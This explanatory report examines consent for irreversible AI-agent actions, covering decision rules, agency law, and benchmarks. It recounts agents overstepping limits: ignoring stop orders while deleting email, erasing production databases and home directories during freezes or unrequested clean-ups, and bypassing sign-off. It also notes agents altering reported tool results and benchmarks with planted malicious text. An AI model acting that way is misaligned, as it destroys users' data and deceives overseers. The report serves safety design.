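# Verifiable consent for irreversible actions taken by AI agents

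## Why an irreversible action needs more than an instruction

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, moving files, sending messages and spending money, while a plain chatbot only produces text. People can undo most of what an agent does, but they can't unsend an email to a customer or recover a non-refundable payment. Verifiable consent means that before an agent takes an irreversible action like these, the person it works for has agreed to that particular action, and there is evidence of the agreement that someone else can check. Medicine and the law have long dealt with similar requirements between humans. This became a practical problem for software in 2025 and 2026, when agents with access to real accounts destroyed data that their users wanted to keep.

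In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her personal inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue's posts, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, include a screenshot of the next few minutes. She asks what the agent is doing, writes "Do not do that", then tells it twice more to stop, but the delete commands keep running. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the process.

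The cause seems to have been an ordinary technical limit. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything the agent reads goes into the same window as the conversation. When the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a shorter summary, which developers call compaction. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the summary dropped her instruction to wait. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, but her instruction was only in the chat, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent added the instruction to the memory file afterwards.

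Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had missed one. The size of the loss is also unclear. The commands in the screenshot sent mail to the trash, from which she may have recovered some of it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. These uncertainties matter less for the question of consent, because Yue had withheld permission in plain words. There was no lasting record of her refusal, and nothing in the system checked for it when the delete commands ran.

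Seven months earlier, an agent from Replit, a company that sells an AI coding service, had deleted the production (live) database of a company founder, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on all changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's own report, which mentions both the freeze and the lack of permission. The instruction was therefore most likely still in the agent's context, and forgetting probably does not explain the deletion. Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in a conversation, and no part of the system checked the delete command against it. Replit then changed the software around the agent. Fortune (2025) lists an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code.

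In July 2026 the technology investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own documents. He was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with the GPT-5.6 Sol model on a high-autonomy setting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a sub-agent misread $HOME, the name programs use for that directory, during a clean-up task and ran a permanent delete command on the whole directory. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI traced most such reports to sessions with full access, no sandbox (a walled-off area that contains mistakes) and no automatic review.

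Nobody had asked Shumer. A better record would have done little for him, because a user has no reason to say in advance that he wants to keep his home directory. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually fixed the bug by making Codex verify the target of a deletion before running it. That check should catch a wrong path, but it cannot establish whether the user wanted a clean-up at all. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a developer, Joey Kudish, whose agent finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had never requested.

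### Access, authority and consent

Here, *the person* means the human an agent acts for, whom agency law calls the principal. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects the person cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost or before a deadline they may well miss.

Under this definition, whether an action is irreversible depends on the person's circumstances as well as on the command. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor who had asked it to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reported that he recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. For a user without Dropbox or some other backup, the same deletion would have been permanent. Users also cannot simply rely on the agent's output to determine whether an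 action can be undone. After the Replit deletion, the agent's output stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

*Consent* is a decision to let a particular act go ahead, made by someone who is entitled to make it and knows what the agent will do. *Authority* is the power the person has given the agent to act for them, and the limits on that power. A *consent record* is the stored evidence of who agreed to what, when, on what information and within what limits.

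An agent's own account is a poor record of consent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a security breach in which agents had altered the reported results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Many agents also keep no separate record of permissions, leaving them scattered through the conversation. Hua and colleagues built a system that looks for broken promises in the logs of an agent's actions. It found at least one broken promise in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents' software to record permissions and other security-relevant facts as structured data. The false alarm rate was about 7% in both versions.

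An agent's access determines whether it can take an action. It doesn't show that the agent has permission or that the person decided on the action, though people tend to confuse the three. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, an Amazon agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. That access let it make a production change without permission, bypassing the required two-person sign-off and taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. Agents can also overstep without borrowed access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model has a greater tendency than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, though at low absolute rates.

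Shumer's case is harder to classify. He had arguably permitted deletions in general by choosing a setting that let the agent work largely on its own, but he had clearly not decided to erase his home directory. OpenAI seems to accept that general permission differs from a decision to delete specific files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports the company's position that these deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode.

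This is also why an instruction is not enough. An instruction normally gives authority at the start, before anyone knows exactly which act it will lead to. "Find me a house and book it" authorizes a booking without specifying which house. This hardly matters when the act is reversible, because the person can look at the result and change it. But when the act is final, the person can only decide before the agent acts.

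### How much of what agents do is irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the best available figure for how often AI agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled tool calls, which are single requests from a model to another program, such as a request to read a file or send a message. The calls came from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models, and the main tables cover 998,481 of them. Claude classified each call from its context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

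I would not lean on the exact number.

Because of the study's privacy constraints, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand, though they validated the classifications against internal data where possible. Claude often could not tell a real transaction from a test. It also could not always see what lay outside the conversation, and conversations tend to leave out facts such as whether a backup exists. The figure also covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls.

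Sampling by call probably understates how often the jobs people give agents include an irreversible act. A long coding job with hundreds of small file edits counts hundreds of times, while an errand that takes five calls and ends in a payment counts five times. Suppose, for illustration, that each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible. A job of 20 calls would then include at least one irreversible act about 15% of the time (1 − 0.992^20), and a job of 100 calls about 55% of the time. Real irreversible calls surely cluster in certain kinds of work, so these figures are only rough indications.

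A small share of actions can still carry most of the harm. Let s be the share of actions that are irreversible, and let r be how many times more a mistake costs when the action is irreversible. If mistakes are equally likely in both groups, the irreversible actions account for this fraction of the expected harm:

s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

With s at 0.008, the fraction reaches one half when r is 124, and r could easily be higher. If a mistaken search wastes fifty cents' worth of someone's time and a mistaken payment loses $5,000, r is 10,000 and the fraction is about 99%. This assumes equal error rates. The actual rates could differ in either direction, but they would have to differ greatly to change the overall result.

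At that 0.8% rate, an agent that stopped only before irreversible calls would stop about once in 125 calls, so requiring consent for them looks practical. Anthropic argues against requiring human approval for every action, saying that this creates friction without necessarily adding safety. Its data on Claude Code, its coding agent, also suggest that users rely less on such approval as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

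Watching an agent and interrupting it is a reasonable way to supervise reversible work, but it does much less for acts that are over in seconds. Cross mentions a Claude Code incident of September 2026 in which the agent deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to modify only a test copy. A person has to decide on such acts beforehand, and even then the decision protects them only if they read the question, since people also approve dangerous requests.

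### What the law offers, and Mara's booking

Medicine and law have dealt with irreversible choices for much longer than software developers have. Informed consent rules set out what a patient must know before their agreement to a treatment counts. Cooling-off rules give buyers a fixed period to withdraw from certain contracts. Advance directives are documents in which people state what should happen if they later cannot decide, and the law on them addresses how far those instructions apply to situations the author did not foresee. Rules on surrogate decision-making determine who may choose for someone who cannot, and by what standard.

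A single ordinary errand brings in all four. Mara asks her agent to book a holiday house for $5,000, and the booking is non-refundable. Her agent can search, compare and draft messages to owners without troubling her. Before it pays, it or its developer has to deal with the following, roughly in this order:

1. Decide whether the act needs Mara's consent at all. Looking at houses does not; the payment does.
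2. Check that the instruction came from Mara and how far it reaches. Her saved card details show only that the agent is able to pay.
3. Tell her what she needs to know, including the fact that she will not get the money back if she cancels.
4. Ask her in a way that gets a real decision out of her.
5. Store her answer as a consent record, and compare it with the actual booking immediately before paying, in case the price or the dates have changed.
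6. Allow a wait in which she can change her mind, if the house will still be there at the end of it.
7. If she gave permission in advance, for instance for any house by the lake under $6,000, work out whether that permission covers this one.
8. If Mara is unreachable or unable to decide, find out whether anyone else may decide for her, and otherwise leave the house unbooked.
9. If she says afterwards that she never agreed, use the record to establish what happened and who should bear the loss.

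## Deciding which actions need the person's consent

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says that organizations that use AI agents should define significant checkpoints that require human approval, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". That seems right, but whoever builds the agent still has to work out which actions those are.

### A test of irreversibility

Five questions sort most cases:

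1. Can anyone undo the act?
2. Who can: the agent, the person, or only somebody else?
3. What does undoing it cost?
4. How long does the chance last?
5. Do effects on other people, or legal effects, remain afterwards?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict standard for a full undo. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already have the power to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may supply the record without giving the agent the power to restore anything.

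*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an act as irreversible if undoing it would be prohibitively costly, as does the definition used here. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that who authorizes an act doesn't affect whether it is irreversible. Mara's approval would make the booking legitimate, but her money would be just as hard to get back.

For six ordinary acts, the answers look roughly like this:

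| Act | Who can undo it, and at what cost | Until when | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a file to the trash | The person or the agent, for free | Until the trash empties, often after 30 days | Nothing |
| Permanent deletion | Nobody, unless a backup exists | As long as the backup lasts | The loss of any work newer than the backup |
| Sent email | Nobody; a second email can only correct it | A few seconds, if the mail service delays sending | The recipient's knowledge, and whatever they do with it |
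| Bank transfer | The recipient, or sometimes the bank | Often only until the payment settles | Possibly a dispute over getting the money back |
| Signed contract | The other party, or the person if the law or the contract allows it | Until any right to withdraw expires | Legal duties, and the other side's reliance on them |
| Mara's booking | The owner, if willing; otherwise she loses $5,000 | Until the agent pays | Other guests whom the owner has turned away |

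Email is the hardest of these to classify. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats an erroneous notification as something the agent can compensate for by sending a cancellation message. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each view suits some emails. A second message corrects a wrong meeting time quite well, but it can't undo sending a salary list to the wrong client. An agent may not know which kind of email it is about to send, so the irreversible class is the safer default.

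Legal effects need a separate question because they can arise before any money or data moves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. It rates drafts as fully reversible, transfers of funds as irreversible, and regulatory filings as irreversible "with legal effect". Signing a contract is similar to filing because it immediately gives the other side a claim against the person, even if the first payment is months away.

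The test gives degrees of irreversibility, and the right response depends on the degree. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes. An agent may simply take an action that has no outside effect. If it can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then tell the person. If it can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost, it should ask or stay within a budget the person has approved. If recovery needs other people or an open-ended effort, it should ask every time. It should never take an irreversible action on its own, although the person may explicitly authorize one.

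### Making the act reversible first

Often the agent can replace an irreversible action with one that can be undone. It can move a file to the trash, save an email as a draft, ask the owner to hold the dates, or save a copy of the current state before it edits anything. Delaying an action can also leave time to cancel it. For Mara, a free 24-hour hold would secure the house and leave the $5,000 decision open.

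Another reason to prefer this is that an agent can learn what a user wants by acting when the user can correct the action afterwards, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out. Mara may not know that she minds a steep staircase until she sees the house her agent has put on hold. If the hold is free, she can turn the house down at no cost, and the agent has learned more than it would have from a general question about her preferences.

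Restoring a snapshot to undo an agent's action can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that a colleague edited after the agent did. When the colleague had changed a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in every trial. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had since added, even though the database then matched its original state exactly.

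Recovery can also depend on details the agent doesn't see. In the same set of experiments, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a rich editor. A developer who relies on a snapshot should test the whole recovery path and keep the copy where the agent can't delete it, as Dropbox happened to do for Baude's lecture notes. A snapshot can't undo a disclosure once an outsider has read the information. If the snapshot fails, the agent should treat the edit as irreversible.

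Wrongly promising people that they can undo an action may be worse than promising nothing, since people take less care over a decision they expect to reverse. The interface in *Task-State Governance* previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it would leave in place.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Some acts stay irreversible whatever the agent does. For these, a simple rule compares the expected benefit of a question with its cost. The agent should ask when

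p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the person would refuse the act, L is the unrecoverable loss, d is the chance that asking catches an unwanted act, and c is the burden of asking.

The rule is a special case of the value of information, an older idea from decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The agent estimates how good its best decision would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the value of deciding now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the burden of asking.

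To get from there to the rule, let v be the value to the person of an act they do want. The expected values are:

- Act at once: (1 − p) × v − p × L
- Ask first: (1 − p) × v − p × (1 − d) × L − c

The difference between the two is p × L × d − c, which does not depend on v. This assumes that the agent would otherwise go ahead and that the person never refuses an action they want.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that Mara would refuse the house her agent has picked. The loss is $5,000. A question costs her $20, counting both her attention and the risk that someone else takes the house while she thinks. If asking always catches a mistake, then

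0.02 × $5,000 × 1 = $100

which is well above $20, so the agent should ask. The numbers are made up, but the conclusion survives fairly large changes to them. Asking still pays as long as p stays above 0.4%, or, with p at 2%, as long as the question catches more than one unwanted booking in five. The value d = 1 is certainly too generous, since people approve things they have not read; measured values belong with the design of approval prompts.

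A refund would reduce the benefit of asking. If the owner returned 80% of the price on cancellation, L would fall to $1,000 and the expected benefit to $20, which barely covers the cost of asking.

Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The questions in those tests were about missing facts and preferences, though, so the results support the general approach more than its use for deciding when to ask permission.

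A bigger worry is that if the agent estimates p itself, the rule fails in exactly the cases where the agent has misunderstood something. The Codex sub-agent that erased Shumer's home directory was attempting a clean-up, and would presumably have put the chance of a refusal close to zero. It would be better to base p on past refusals and errors for that type of action, or at least to set a minimum value for it. With a minimum of one in a thousand and a home directory worth $50,000 to its owner, the expected benefit of asking is $50, so the agent asks.

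The rule also leaves out losses that have no price, such as the loss of a year of lecture notes or the harm from a blunt message sent to an estranged brother. Any number assigned to these losses would be close to arbitrary, and whether the action needs consent would depend on that number.

The rule also leaves out the person's right to decide. Suppose the agent predicts Mara's taste so well that p is practically zero. Under the rule, it should book without asking, and she would probably like the house. But it's her money and her holiday, and she may want to choose for herself. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) distinguishes between improving what the agent believes, which an answer to a question can do, and changing what it has authority to do, which requires a verified act of consent or revocation. So the rule can help decide whether to check again on something the person has already authorized,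 but it can't replace the authorization, even when the calculation strongly favors acting without asking.

### How well models decide for themselves

A developer could instead let the model judge when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned out of a downloads folder. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

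All ten models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, but the drop ranged from 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. In the purchasing scenarios, which are closest to Mara's booking, one model chose to act 12.6% of the time and another 77.0%. Whether her agent asked before paying could depend largely on which model her software used.

These effects are rough. Each feature has only 12 pairs, which Pochampally built from three families of scenarios. His review found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. The human reference is also weak. Three computer-science students labeled the scenarios, and their agreement on whether the agent should act was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of .543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their agreement on which of the four responses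 was right was lower, at .437. The students' majority label moved by only about 10 points on the reversibility pairs, less than any model did. This could mean that the models were too cautious or that the students were careless, and three people are too few to settle it.

Agreement with the students was a poor guide. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that mostly asks for permission when it finds a risky word. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

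Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools. Every model asked for permission less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments and in 4.2% of its task runs. The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol was much smaller, from 19.2% to 15.8%. The experiment does not identify the cause, because several things changed at once. In the task version, the model had to construct the action itself, and the prompt did not mention permission. But real agents work in conditions much more like the task version, so a developer who tests only a model's judgments is likely to overestimate how often it will ask.

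The models did far better with written rules. Three of them received policies that stated when an action was allowed and when it needed approval, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of case) was between 97.3% and 100%. In all six wrong decisions, the model asked a question when it didn't need to. In a separate study with five model families, models acted in only 2 of 600 cases where the policy required approval.

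I take this as good evidence that current models can apply a clear rule when it is in their context. But the rule may not stay there. Yue's instruction to wait was also clear, and by her account compaction removed it.

### Failing to ask and asking too much

Users complain about agents that act without asking and about agents that ask unnecessarily. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents handling delegated tasks badly, and sorted the 6,623 failures they found into 23 categories. In 276 failures (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action when it should have asked first. In 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should clearly have continued.

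That ratio of more than three to one doesn't measure how often each error happens. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, and across the 23 categories the Reddit counts had almost no correlation with how many participants in a follow-up survey had experienced each failure. The survey is more useful for judging how much the errors matter. Its 73 experienced users gave needless asking an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, among the mildest failures. Failure to ask was among the failures they considered both severe and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but the result fits the asking rule, in which a needless question causes a loss of c and a missing one can cause a loss of L.

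Still, c grows with repetition. If Mara reflexively says yes to the agent's tenth question of the day, that question has used up her attention and lowered d for the questions that matter. Mild annoyance is therefore a reason to keep the list of actions that require consent short.

### Who should classify the actions

A fixed list of actions that need consent gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. However, competent people disagree about what belongs on it. Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets toolmakers label their tools as, for example, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared those labels with their own registry and found differences for 118 of 481 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched it, and most of the rest were stricter than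 the registry's.

A cautious list can also lead to far too many consent requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a gate that requires consent for every action whose effects it doesn't class as exactly restorable. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have stopped 1,904 times, at about 22% of all calls. Anthropic put the irreversible share of real calls at 0.8%. The benchmark tasks probably contain more consequential actions than everyday use, but a gap this large suggests that a list should distinguish actions that are awkward to reverse from those that can't be reversed.

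Lists can distinguish actions by more than tool name. In *POLAR* (2026), developers declare whether one action reverses another, compensates for it with some loss, or can reverse it only while a stated condition holds. Software then searches for a way back from the current state. A booking with free cancellation until Friday would count as reversible on Thursday and irreversible on Saturday, provided developers had declared the deadline correctly.

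A model can read the cancellation terms on a page that no preset list covers. But *DelegationBench* found that equivalent wordings of the same question changed how often one model chose to act by as much as 52.5 points, which makes its judgment too unstable to be the only safeguard on a $5,000 payment.

It is sensible to use both a list and a model's judgment, but not to give them equal power. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then lets listed low-risk ones through, and sends everything else to a person. A model can be added to this gate if it is only allowed to make the treatment of an action stricter. Software outside the model should enforce the list and treat any action not on it as irreversible until someone has classified it. Relaxing an entry should require a documented decision by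 the developer or the person.

The list would let Mara's agent place free holds but require it to ask her before any payment. Suppose one owner's terms turn a hold into a paid booking after 24 hours. The list would allow the hold because it records only that the tool places holds, but the model can read the terms and ask Mara first. If another page describes a $5,000 payment as fully refundable, the agent should still ask her, because the page may be wrong and the model cannot remove payments from the list.

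## Checking who gave the authority and how far it reaches

Mara's agent must ask her before it pays for the house. Her yes counts only if it comes from her, and it covers only what she meant to allow. The agent also relies on her first message to take many smaller steps, such as writing to owners and accepting their house rules, and she never sees most of these steps. Agency law, which determines when one person's acts bind another, has long had to decide how much such a message authorizes. Its answers are useful to developers even though an AI system isn't an agent in the legal sense.

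### Actual and apparent authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, is the standard summary of US agency law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to do so, based on what the principal has told or shown it. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's goal. Under section 2.03, an agent has *apparent authority* when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

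Suppose Mara sends a human assistant to book a house for at most $5,000, and the assistant books one for $7,000. The assistant had no actual authority to do that. But if Mara had told the owner that the assistant handles all her travel, the owner could probably make her pay the $7,000, and she would have to recover the difference from the assistant. Apparent authority protects the owner, who had no way to know about her limit, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to ignore it.

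A developer should therefore check whether the agent has actual authority for an act. If a booking site accepts a payment, that shows only that the site is willing to rely on the information it receives.

Actual authority also depends on when the agent acts and what the consequences are. An instruction that was clear in March may not authorize a booking in June if the agent has since learned that Mara canceled her holiday. According to a comment on section 2.02, even a broad grant probably excludes side acts with major legal effects, such as pledging the principal's property as security. By that standard, "book it" covers accepting an owner's ordinary house rules, but probably not a clause that makes Mara liable without limit for damage by other guests.

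Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, argue that agency increasingly describes how people use AI agents. That is a fair description, but AI agents don't meet the legal definition of agency, which requires two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and owes them duties of loyalty. Software cannot legally agree to act or owe such duties, and a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that in August 2026 a US appeals court similarly called an AI shopping agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", though the court was interpreting a computer-crime statute and did not rule on agency law.

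So Mara cannot recover $2,000 from her AI agent as she could from a human assistant. The Restatement's test also needs adapting, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A workable substitute is to ask whether a reasonable person who had read everything Mara told the agent would conclude that she wanted this act done now. An auditor can apply that test afterwards without knowing the model's internal state, as long as a record of her words survives.

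### How the law narrows a general grant

A *power of attorney* is a document in which one person (the principal) authorizes another (the agent) to act for them. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that more than half of US states have adopted in some version, allows the principal to grant authority to do everything the principal could do. Even with that grant, the agent needs express authorization under section 201 to make a gift, change a beneficiary, create or alter a living trust, delegate the authority to someone else, or perform certain other acts. The model form in section 301 has a separate line for the principal's initials beside each of these powers.

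Most of the acts on that list give property away or change who will receive it, usually for nothing in return. A change of beneficiary may go unnoticed until the principal has died. Unless the document provides otherwise, section 217 of the Act also caps the size of gifts, and section 201 stops agents who are not close relatives from using these powers to acquire the principal's property for themselves.

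The law sometimes also regulates the form of the authority. Under the *equal dignity rule*, if a contract must be in writing, the agent's authority to make it must be in writing too. California has such a rule in section 2309 of its Civil Code. Without it, people could avoid a writing requirement by sending an agent. A developer can apply the same idea to AI agents. If the law requires a signature on a document, a thumbs-up in a chat window is not enough to authorize an AI agent to sign it.

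A few choices belong to the person alone. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack capacity, but nothing in it permits anyone to consent on their behalf to marriage, civil partnership, sexual relations or adoption (section 27), or to make voting decisions for them (section 29). Someone else can sometimes carry out such a choice. A British voter may appoint a proxy to cast the ballot, but the voter is still supposed to choose the candidate.

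For AI agents, these rules suggest three classes of act:

| Class | What the agent needs from the person | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | An instruction whose goal reasonably includes the act | Comparing houses; placing a free hold; accepting ordinary house rules |
| Specific | Words that name this kind of act, preferably with a limit | Giving money away; changing a beneficiary; signing a long lease; handing the task to another company's agent; widening its own access |
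| Personal | The person's own decision; the agent may only prepare the paperwork or deliver the result | Marrying; consenting to an adoption; voting |

The law doesn't dictate every entry on the list. No statute forbids someone from having software write the message that ends an engagement, so that act fits the specific class, even if it is distasteful. An agent widening its own access is on the list by analogy with the rules on self-dealing and on passing authority to others. An agent that can grant itself new powers can get around every other limit.

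These classes do not depend on whether an action is irreversible. "Find me a house and book it" puts the payment in the general class, but the payment still needs Mara's consent because it is irreversible. Changing the beneficiary of her life insurance is usually easy to reverse while she is alive, yet it needs words that specifically authorize it.

There is good reason to read powers of attorney narrowly, since they often run for years and many remain in use after the principal has lost the ability to correct a mistake. Booking holidays may not need such a strict rule, because Mara can usually be reached by message. But that also means her agent can easily follow one, by asking her for the specific words.

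### Why access does not prove authority

Most agents reach other services with an access token, a piece of data that the service issues after the person logs in and clicks "Allow". The agent sends the token with each request, and the service checks that it is genuine, has not expired and covers this type of request, such as making bookings. In an ordinary setup, the service has no record of what task the person has set today, what price she has in mind or whether she has changed her mind since. If Mara approved a token in March to let the agent move a flight, the same token may also work in June for a $5,000 house. Amazon's Kiro likewise had working credentials when it made its unapproved change.

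Developers can narrow the gap between access and authority by limiting a token to one merchant, a maximum amount and one hour. A signed mandate can carry such limits in a form that the merchant can verify. When a principal withdraws authority, outsiders may not know, so apparent authority can outlast actual authority under section 3.11 of the Restatement. Similarly, if Mara tells her agent to stop but the booking site still accepts the token, a confused agent or a thief can still spend her money. The developer should therefore cancel the token at the site too.

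The agent also has to know whose words it is reading, since its context window mixes Mara's instructions with web pages, owners' emails and messages from other agents. In agency law, only the principal's own words or conduct can create authority, so an agent's claim to have it isn't enough. An owner's email that "your client has agreed to the premium package" is therefore no evidence that Mara agreed. The agent should accept new authority only through a channel tied to her, such as the app she is logged in to. The login proves only that someone had her phone or password, so a large payment may justify asking her to confirm her identity again.

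### The website's permission

Mara can't give her agent permission on behalf of the site where it will book. The leading US case on this is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop from a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity's access was probably unlawful because Amazon had not authorized it, regardless of what users had permitted. Ballard Spahr notes that stays pending appeal kept the injunction from taking effect.

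On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that the user is the one accessing Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that this depended heavily on the software's design. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. A court might well rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's servers.

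Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The March decision is therefore no longer good support for the view that a site's refusal overrides the user's permission under the hacking statute. The August ruling doesn't establish the opposite either, because the court decided who was accessing the site, not whether Perplexity had authorization, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. The case has gone back to the district court, and according to Rijo, Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service.

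Mara's agent should check those terms separately. If a booking site bans agents, she may lose her account or end up in a dispute over the booking, even if she approved every detail. The agent should tell her about that risk before she decides, or leave her to book the house herself.

### How often agents exceed their authority

For *AuthorizationBench*, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks with simulated services. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions the user has not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account and then reports the correct fix has completed the task but exceeded its authority.

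Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 19.2% of the resulting 6,864 runs, the agent did something on the list. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

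The benchmark's tasks come from known failures, and each puts some pressure on the agent, such as an urgent item next to the one it should handle or an old instruction that no longer applies. The results therefore don't show that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. But the benchmark counts only actions listed in advance for each task as breaches, so it misses any other overstepping. It can also be hard to decide whether an action is a breach. In one run, the user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer marked this as a breach, but the AI judge did not. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs that the human checked.

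In 91 matched pairs of tasks, overstepping would cause direct harm, such as lost money or data, in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *DelegationBench*, models showed caution mostly when judging proposed actions, whereas here they had to carry out a task. A developer shouldn't rely on the risk of harm to keep an agent within its authority.

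Another 87 pairs compared malicious text planted in the agent's surroundings with ordinary pressures. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with planted text. Protecting agents against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

#### Does asking keep agents within bounds?

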